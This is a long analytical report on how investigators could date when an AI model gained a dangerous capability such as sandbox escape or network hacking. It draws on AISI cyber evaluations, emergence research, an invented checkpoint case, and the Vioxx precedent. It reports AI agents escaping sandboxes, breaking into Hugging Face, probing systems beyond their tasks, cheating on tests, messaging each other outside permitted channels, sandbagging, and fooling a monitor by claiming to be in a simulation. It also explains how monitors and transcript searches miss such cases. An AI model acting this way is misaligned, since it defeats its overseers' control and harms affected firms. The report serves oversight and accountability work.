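California responded to the 2026 incidents mostly by strengthening outside checks. In September, Governor Newsom signed legislation creating a system for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. The main bills are AB 1405 and SB 813, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) lists agents that defeated companies' security protocols among the reasons for further action. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including a "kill switch". On November 18, the governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

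Certified reviewers could help date a dangerous capability if they see a developer's records before an incident, when nobody yet knows which date will matter. Whether they see those records depends on whether developers have to hire them and what access they get. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or Cal OES.

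The federal government has moved toward limiting state AI laws, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and called for legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Later that month, according to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.

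SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Cal OES may also let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting instead, if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer that chooses this option but fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, American developers would have fewer dated records to produce after the next incident. The records they made for the AI Office would still exist, and an American court could order a developer to hand over its copies.

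## Testing the claim that a capability appeared suddenly

If no record from before an incident shows the capability, the developer may say that it appeared suddenly and there was nothing to record. This claim matters most for constructive knowledge, because it would be unfair to blame a developer for not foreseeing an ability that no earlier model had even in part.

"Sudden" can mean that a new model does things its predecessor couldn't come close to doing, that a test score jumped, or that people noticed something they had been missing. In the invented case, a checkpoint could escape its sandbox from February 3, but nobody understood this until June 15, so to the staff the capability seemed to arrive in June. A score can jump because testers gave the model a better harness, more time or an easier pass mark. Only a jump in ability from one model to the next supports the claim that nobody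 could have seen it coming, and only until the developer has a checkpoint with the capability, because a good enough test could then find it.

### Why pass-or-fail scores make steady progress look abrupt

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. If a model succeeds at each of n steps with probability p, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, it completes the whole attack with probability pⁿ. Before its first failure it gets through this many steps on average:

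p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For an attack of 32 steps:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its rate of complete attacks rises by only about 3 percentage points, too little to notice in ten attempts. If its successor reaches 97% per step, complete attacks rise from 3% to 38%. A tester who recorded only complete attacks would report that the ability appeared suddenly, but one who counted steps would have seen the average number completed double with the earlier improvement.

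Having few attempts makes this worse. A model with a 3% success rate has about a 70% chance of scoring zero on ten attempts. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with any success rate up to 26%.

The developer can reasonably reply that an attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may do little damage, so the danger can rise abruptly even if the underlying skill doesn't. This is a good reason to care about complete attacks. But a developer who knows the success rate per step can estimate roughly when complete attacks will begin, so the surprise is excusable only if the developer lacked those figures and had no good reason to collect them.

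### What researchers have found about emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about this since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero and larger ones did much better. Wei and his colleagues acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement.

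In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo scored models' arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden improvement became a smooth one. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. They did not claim that real jumps are impossible.

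Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Rosie Zhao and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these cases in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned the skill and others didn't, with few in between. The share that learned it rose smoothly as model size increased, but any single model could still show a jump.

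This may be the best research support for a developer's claim that a skill appeared suddenly, because a developer usually trains one large model at a time and can't see what share of such models would gain the skill. But it is a limited excuse, because if the chance of gaining the skill had already been rising from model to model, a careful developer would have tested each new one for it.

Research on long tasks is less helpful to developers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the 2026 paper that defines a capability by the chance of solving a task, found that when models were trained only on single steps, their success on longer problems closely followed the combined probability of the steps. A jump in success on those problems is therefore predictable from the step scores. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, found that steps are often not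 independent. Models made more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this. Fixing such a weakness could raise success on long tasks by more than the step scores predict.

Most of these experiments used simple problems or small models, so they can't establish whether a particular hacking skill appeared suddenly. Investigators still need the scores of the models in question.

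### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. It also said the model's cyber skills had emerged without targeted training.

Anthropic's statement suggests that the hacking skill was foreseeable, although a reader could easily take "emerged" to mean the opposite. If the skill follows from general progress in programming and autonomy, a developer can watch that progress for warning signs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees the same pattern across the industry. The lack of targeted training does help Anthropic answer an accusation that it set out to build a hacking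 tool.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in which models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

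The first complete attack is the weaker evidence of a jump, although it got the attention. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none of its ten. If the two models were equally good and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's by chance about 11% of the time.

The averages are more informative. In the simple model above, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step and Mythos Preview's 22 steps to about 97.6%, so the failure rate roughly halved. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would complete the attack in 22% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 46%. Both did somewhat worse, probably because a few steps are much harder than the rest. By AISI's figures, then, Mythos Preview was a large improvement over a model that was already getting halfway through the network.

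Opus 4.6 completed the full attack on The Last Ones in none of 10 attempts, an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview in three, and a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, in six. This looks more like a steep climb than a single leap. The newer checkpoint also completed a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". An investigator should ask when Anthropic saved the early checkpoint and what its own tests of it showed.

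The shared name caused confusion like that over GM's unlabelled switch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some people who thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were relying on scores for the early checkpoint. GPT-5.5 was very close to that checkpoint, and AISI recorded three completions in ten for both. But the version Anthropic gave to outside organisations was considerably stronger.

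### How far ahead of the trend was it?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into an index and fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

This is good evidence of a real jump that the scoring rule doesn't explain. Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to four sets of tests, including ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for partial progress on each flaw, and AISI's networks, which Epoch AI scored by steps completed. Older tests concealed the jump because several models had nearly reached the maximum score. A bad measure can therefore hide a sudden improvement as well as falsely suggest one.

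The capability came seven months ahead of the trend, but somebody extending Epoch AI's line in April would still have expected this level around November 2026. A developer could fairly say that it had planned to have stronger sandboxes by the autumn and that the capability came earlier than expected, but it could hardly say that nobody expected the capability at all.

Whether there was a jump also depends on the skill. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws, but an uncertain one in finding new flaws. At 21 notable organisations, serious flaws recorded in April exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142%, and in May by 262%. This increase could reflect a leap in models' ability to find flaws, but the organisations were also spending far more on the search because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same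 money.

### Could earlier models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a security startup, tested this a few days after the announcement. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had publicised and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Their results varied widely on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, and only one model recovered the full explanation.

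Anthropic's model had searched whole codebases, while AISLE's models received the right piece of code and some background. Fort acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws unaided. He also has a stake in the result, since AISLE's product can run on many companies' models and he argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

Chase Brower, a reader, suggested a fairer test after publication. He gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Most of the models were closer to flagging all code than to telling the two versions apart. Overall, a warning was only 1.5 times as likely for faulty code as for repaired code. If one function in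 1,000 has a flaw, such a warning raises the chance that a given function is flawed from 0.1% to 0.15%.

One of the models, GPT-OSS-120b, was right in all six runs. OpenAI published its weights in August 2025, so a model could recognise this flaw in isolated code at least eight months before Anthropic's announcement. This ability is much narrower than the one Anthropic described.

The opposite test gives the new model a whole program that older tools have already searched. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. The result may also mean that curl had few flaws left for any tool to find.

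The designs support different conclusions about earlier models:

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Small models on isolated faulty code | Whether they can explain a flaw once someone has found the right place |
| The same models on faulty and repaired code | Whether they recognise the flaw or merely suspect most code |
| A new model on a program that older tools have searched | How much it adds to them, if there are flaws left |
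| Counts of reported flaws before and after a release | Little, unless the spending is known |
| Old and new models on a complete attack with the same budget | How close the old model came to the same capability |

To test a claim that the ability to find software flaws appeared suddenly, an investigator would give the older model the whole program, the same budget as the newer model and no hints, then count its false alarms as well as its discoveries.

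### Forecasts that were too slow

Like staff warnings, forecasts made before an incident are free of hindsight. AISI measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

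The difference is large for anyone planning safeguards. Suppose a model can handle one-hour tasks and would be dangerous if it could handle eight-hour tasks. Getting there takes three doublings, or 24 months at the November rate and about 14 at the February rate. A developer relying on the November estimate would therefore expect the danger about ten months later than one using the February estimate. AISI's February estimate was internal at first, so nobody can blame a developer for not using it that month, though a large developer had its own test results.

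The estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can show that the model was above the trend but not reliably by how much. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on any one unusual model.

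AISI was surprised again in December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on its hardest test network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

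Chance can't explain this difference, though it might explain the difference in complete attacks on The Last Ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a dozen attempts, its true success rate was probably below 22%, while GPT-6 Astra's was probably above 76%. In the simple model, if the attack has ten or more steps, the failure rate per step probably fell at least fivefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also treats the result as a jump, though its subtitle refers to "unrelenting progress".

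Other tests suggest that the older model was closer to succeeding than its record of failure implies. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85%. On avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. A model with an 85% chance of completing each of 32 tasks would complete all of them about once in 180 attempts, while a model with a chance near 100% would almost always do so. Irregular's tasks are not the steps of AISI's network, so this only illustrates how a modest difference on each step could make one model fail every attempt and the other succeed every time.

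There are two more reasons for caution about "never". First, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Second, a model that fails a hard test can still be dangerous to a real company, especially if it has help. Months before AISI published this result, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, one ran its own code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method that another model's agent had used first.

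An investigator who looks only at success rates would also miss progress between models that always succeed. Both Astra models have a perfect score, but Constantin reports that the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results give developers some support, because a public body that specialises in testing these models repeatedly expected slower progress. A developer that made the same mistake wasn't necessarily careless. But this excuse gets weaker each time progress beats the forecast. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. By December, a careful developer would have planned for the next model to beat the forecast too.

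### Behaviour that rose during OpenAI's training runs

Comparisons between finished models can't show what happened during training. OpenAI has published some evidence on this from its search of old runs after the Hugging Face break-in. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the model probed systems outside its task more often as training went on. Attempts to cheat on tasks also became more common over the runs.

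Records that OpenAI already had show the behaviour growing over the course of training, which counts against a claim that it first appeared in July. A team that had plotted OpenAI's curve during the run could have seen it rising. But OpenAI plotted it afterwards and says hindsight helped it recognise this kind of behaviour, so the published graph doesn't prove that a reviewer in May or June would have plotted the same curve.

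The rise in forbidden behaviour also reflects propensity as well as capability:

rate of success = rate of trying × chance that an attempt works

Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox in 1 out of 1,000 runs early in training and 1 out of 50 later, and 30% of its attempts succeed throughout. Successful escapes rise twentyfold, from 0.03% of runs to 0.6%, although the model is no more capable. OpenAI gives a reason to expect more attempts. In some cases its model received a positive score after using systems it wasn't meant to touch, and training then made that behaviour more likely. The model probably became more skilled as well, but the rate of successful escapes alone can't show how much of the increase came from skill and how much from more frequent attempts.

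The tasks also affect how often models do something forbidden. ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Models broke the rules most when they were stuck. If a developer gives a model more impossible tasks late in training, forbidden behaviour can increase even if neither the model's skill nor its general inclination has changed.

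OpenAI's graphs of messages between agents show that whether a jump appears can depend on which messages are counted. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat during the run, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. However, OpenAI drew the graph of the more serious kind on an enlarged scale, which makes the rise look steeper.

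An investigator should ask OpenAI for the calendar dates along the bottom of these graphs, the number of runs behind each point and the definition of each category. With the dates, the investigator could use the curves to estimate when the behaviour had become common enough for a routine check to find it, which bears on constructive knowledge.

### A checklist for claims of suddenness

An investigator who hears that a capability appeared suddenly should ask for five things:

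1. Raw scores. The developer should supply the result of every attempt by the new model and its predecessors, including failures and runs it excluded. The exclusions can decide the outcome. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat, which it detected more often than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. If a developer counts cheating as failure for one model and as success for the next, it creates a jump.

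2. Partial credit. The investigator should find out how far earlier models got before they failed, and whether they failed at the same point. Danger ratings need the same treatment, because they are pass-or-fail scores with names. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity and said before releasing Astra that it could not rule out "Critical", the next level. A model can stay at "High" while it improves a great deal, then reach "Critical" through one small further gain.

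3. Neighbouring models. These include the previous release, unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints and rivals' models from the same months. If a rival reached a similar level at about the same time, as GPT-5.5 did with the early Mythos Preview, general progress is a likelier explanation than a freak result. Where the developer has kept the old checkpoints, testing them again is better than relying on old scores.

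4. Equal budgets. In AISI's comparison on The Last Ones, the newest models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, while the two oldest had 10 million. AISI marks this on its chart, but a reader who took only the final scores would credit the models with gains that partly came from the budget. The harness, the instructions and the number of attempts should match as well. If they can't, the developer should at least report what the new model scores under the old conditions.

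5. Earlier forecasts. The investigator should ask for dated predictions of when the capability would arrive, including internal projections, plans for new safeguards and the reasons for their deadlines. If a January plan expected a model that could break into companies by the summer, the developer can't say in July that nobody saw it coming. If the plan gave a date in 2027 and explained the estimate with the test results available at the time, the developer has good evidence that its surprise was genuine.

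## Dating a capability from old models and old transcripts

If a developer has kept its old checkpoints and transcripts, an investigator can often date a capability without relying on anyone's memory. Testers run the checkpoints again to estimate the date of presence, and analysts search the transcripts for the date of first record. The order of the work matters:

1. Write down the definition of the capability, the harness, the computing budget and the number of attempts before anyone sees a result.
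2. List every surviving checkpoint with the date the developer saved it, including checkpoints of unreleased models, and mark the gaps.
3. Run the same test on each checkpoint and check every success by hand.
4. Search the transcripts from the same months.
5. Report an interval instead of a day, and leave one end open if the evidence doesn't support a date there.

Testing old models on the same task is practical as long as somebody can still run them. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two simulated networks, at several computing budgets.

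### Five checkpoints, 100 attempts each

In a second invented case, a different developer's agent left its sandbox and broke into another firm on May 20. The developer has a checkpoint from the first of each month from January to May. Both sides agree to define the capability as escaping a particular sandbox unaided, in a named harness, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers give each checkpoint 100 attempts.

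| Checkpoint | Successes | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 0 | 0 to 3.0% |
| February 1 | 0 | 0 to 3.0% |
| March 1 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| April 1 | 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| May 1 | 30 | 21% to 40% |

The last column gives 95% confidence ranges, which are one-sided for the two zero scores.

If the single success in March is real, it proves that the March checkpoint could escape the sandbox. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. Testers should therefore read the transcript, check that the sandbox was closed when the attempt began, and repeat the agent's actions on a fresh copy of the sandbox.

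The zeros prove much less. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run of failures 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate of about three divided by the number of attempts. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000, but it never reaches zero.

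If the first three checkpoints all had a success rate of 1%, the January and February checkpoints would still both score zero about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), so those zeros don't establish that the model learned to escape during February.

### How the interval moves with the threshold

The investigator can now work out when the success rate reached any chosen threshold. The last checkpoint whose whole range lies below the threshold gives the earliest date, and the first checkpoint whose whole range lies above it gives the latest date.

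| What counts as having the capability | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Any verified success | Unknown | March 1 |
| A success rate of 1% | Unknown | April 1 |
| 5% | After February 1 | May 1 |
| 10% | After March 1 | May 1 |
| 20% | After April 1 | May 1 |
| 50% | After May 1 | Unknown |

The two sides need to agree on the threshold before seeing the results, because the same 500 attempts can support different dates. A developer that chose the 50% threshold afterward could say that its model lacked the capability until less than three weeks before the break-in, while a claimant who chose any verified success could say that the model had it at least 80 days before.

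More attempts can narrow an interval. If testers gave the February checkpoint another 200 attempts and all of them failed, they could rule out a 1% success rate on February 1, and the 1% row would run from February 1 to April 1. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 for a run of up to 50 million tokens, so 200 attempts would cost about $2,000. The testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, since someone who can stop when the score suits them can influence the date.

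The table also relies on later checkpoints being at least as capable as earlier ones, which is usually but not always true. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A tester who works backwards from the newest checkpoint shouldn't stop at the first checkpoint that scores zero, because an older one may still succeed.

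### When more runs look like more ability

A rare ability may show up only because the developer has started running its models more often. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one escape is about 10% in 100 runs and 99.995% in 10,000 runs.

If a developer makes 100 runs a month from January to May and 10,000 in June, the first escape will probably appear in June, even if the model hasn't changed since January. Staff could sincerely report that the ability was new, but the records wouldn't support them. If there were ten escapes in June, the rate that month was 0.1%. The 500 earlier runs without an escape only put the earlier rate below 0.6%, so it could have been the same.

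An investigator should ask for the number of comparable runs in each month, as well as the number of incidents. In the case of the Hugging Face break-in, METR reported that OpenAI's experiments that July launched tens of thousands of agents. If the company had made only a few hundred similar runs in May, the absence of a comparable attack that month would be weak evidence that its models couldn't carry one out.

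### Today's methods and the methods of the time

Testers need to try to elicit the capability in two sets of runs. The first uses today's best methods, to help establish when the capability was present. The second uses the methods available when the developer saved the checkpoint, to help establish whether the developer should have known about the capability (constructive knowledge).

| Methods of the time | Today's methods | What follows |
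|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The capability was present, and a careful test could have found it |
| Failure | Success | The capability was present, but constructive knowledge needs other evidence |
| Failure | Failure | The tests only put an upper limit on the success rate |
| Success | Failure | The capability was present, and the new setup may be faulty |

How much difference the methods make depends on what has changed, and a new harness may add little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. On 45 hard software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, roughly the same share as rerunning an unchanged setup. The harness mattered more in some cases. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another.

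Other comparisons have found larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own, and differences of up to nearly 48 points elsewhere. Liu and Han's result is more convincing for mature harnesses, because most earlier comparisons lacked repeated runs and could not separate the harness's effect from chance. But an investigator may be comparing a crude harness from a year ago with a good one from today, and comparing the three products doesn't show how much that difference matters.

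*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Someone dating a single dangerous ability should therefore try several harnesses, even if the model's average score is similar with each.

The computing budget often matters more. When AISI measured models' time horizons on hacking tasks, raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A model that failed a developer's test with 2.5 million tokens might therefore have succeeded with a larger budget.

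The gain from a larger token budget varies by task and model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several generations under one procedure. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of hard mathematics problems, while nearly doubling an already large budget for software repairs added only 0.3 points. On the mathematics problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A modern budget therefore won't automatically reveal a dangerous ability in every old checkpoint, which should reassure developers who worry that such tests are unfair.

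Retries and feedback also need to match. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores by 6 to 17 points, depending on the test. On one set of expert questions, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it wasn't.

Testers can partly reconstruct the older result from the newer runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends applying a lower budget to a completed run. Suppose the April checkpoint's six escapes came after 3, 9, 14, 22, 31 and 45 million tokens. A test with a limit of 2.5 million would have recorded none of them, and one with a limit of 10 million would have recorded two. An agent that knows it has a small budget may work differently, so it would be wise to also do some runs with a small budget from the start.

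Whether a developer should have used a larger budget depends on when it ran its tests. AISI wrote in March 2026 that, until recently, extra budget had rarely changed results because many models soon got stuck, and it dated the change to models from November 2025 onwards. A developer that capped its tests at a few million tokens in the summer of 2025 was following normal practice. The same cap would be much harder to excuse in the summer of 2026 if the model was still improving when its budget ran out.

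### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might also fail because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to find the two sandbagging models.

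The second team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and judged all three honest ones to be dishonest. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of the test task, however, restored both underperforming models to their full scores. This is encouraging for dating, because a tester only needs to find out what a checkpoint can do, not prove that it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to recover than models that underperform for their own reasons. Their tests also had clear answers, which a long hacking task may not have.

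Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so if the February checkpoint succeeds only after training, the developer can say that the testers taught it the skill. The testers should take the training demonstration from a similar but different sandbox, so that it doesn't reveal the answer, and give the same training to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also starts to escape, the training probably taught at least part of the skill. The definition should specify from the start whether a success after fine-tuning counts.

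### Searching old transcripts

A transcript search can establish a date even if the checkpoints are gone. The investigator first needs to estimate the search's recall, the share of real cases it finds. Nobody knows how many real cases an archive holds, so the investigator adds some known cases and counts how many the search recovers.

If the search finds 45 of 50 planted transcripts, its recall is about 90%, with a 95% range of 78% to 97%. If it finds all of 100, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the share it misses. A search that recovers four known incidents, as Anthropic's did, could still miss up to half. The planted cases should come from different models, harnesses and months, and the searchers shouldn't know which transcripts are planted. Testing only with obvious escapes will overstate recall for the early, clumsy ones that matter most.

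Planted cases have to pass through the whole process. Many searches begin with a quick filter and send the results to a more careful reviewer. If each stage keeps 90% of the real cases that reach it, the two together keep 81%. The developer should also plant cases everywhere it stores transcripts, since Anthropic's first search lost a batch before any reviewer saw it.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search rejected is a useful extra check, but it can't replace planted cases. If a sample of 300 contains no escapes, then probably fewer than 1% of all the rejected transcripts contain one. In an archive of a million transcripts, nearly 10,000 could still contain an escape that the search missed.

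False alarms determine how much work the search creates. Suppose a million transcripts contain 20 escapes, and the search finds 18 while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless transcripts. It returns 1,018 transcripts, fewer than 2% of them real escapes. At ten minutes each, people could read them all in about 170 hours. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the reading would take about 1,670 hours, and the investigator would probably have to rely on AI for more of it.

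AI reviewers can fail in ways that planted cases may not reveal. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claims of being in a simulation. One remedy is a second reviewer that sees only the actions and their results. A reviewer may also be unable to separate two kinds of behaviour, in which case an investigator should date only the broader category. METR, for example, combined two categories of agents' messages because its classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart.

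The earliest escape that a search finds gives only an upper bound on the date when the capability was first present. The model may have been able to escape before it tried, the developer may have deleted an earlier transcript, or the search may have missed one. A search with 90% recall has a 10% chance of missing the first real escape in the archive. If that escape was in January and the next was in April, missing the first moves the bound three months later.

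An investigator could also test an older checkpoint by starting it from a chosen point in a stored transcript, as Anthropic did with the models in its own incidents, if the developer can restore the state of the sandbox. A success would show only that the older checkpoint could finish the task, because the later model had already done the first part.

Suppose the search in the invented case finds a verified escape from February 20. The investigator could then report: "One of the developer's models was able to escape this sandbox no later than February 20. The success rate reached 1% no later than April 1. The tests do not establish an earliest date for either."

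### How researchers dated the heart risk of rofecoxib

Medical researchers have used old data in much the same way. Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) on September 30, 2004, after a trial called APPROVe found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. An estimated 80 million people had used the drug. That November, Merck's chief executive told a US Senate committee that the combined data from before APPROVe had shown no difference in heart risk between rofecoxib and placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Two groups of researchers went back to the earlier trials to find out when the risk had become detectable.

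In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined 18 randomised trials. They dated each trial by the year its safety data first reached the regulator, a conference or a journal. They then added the trials one at a time and recalculated the risk of a heart attack after each, a method called cumulative meta-analysis.

| Data included | Patients | Heart attacks | p-value |
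|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| With VIGOR, in 2000 | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| With the next trial in 2000 | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| By the end of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
| By the end of 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

By the end of 2000, heart attacks were about 2.3 times as common with rofecoxib as in the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.3. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

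Their date depends heavily on VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients that compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen. Merck had attributed the excess of heart attacks in VIGOR to naproxen protecting the heart. Jüni and colleagues checked this against 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had about 14% fewer heart attacks, a difference far too small to explain VIGOR's result.

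But Merck's claim about placebo was harder to refute with these data. In the placebo-controlled trials, the relative risk was 1.04, almost no difference, but the confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so these trials could not rule out a tripling of the risk.

KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reports that Merck called the analysis "not comprehensive or new" and said it left out two important studies. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, published in Australia, judged that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials had been lacking. In *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), Merck's Norwegian company cited the Swedish medicines agency, which had found that no controlled data showed a difference between rofecoxib and placebo until Merck learned the APPROVe results on September 23, 2004.

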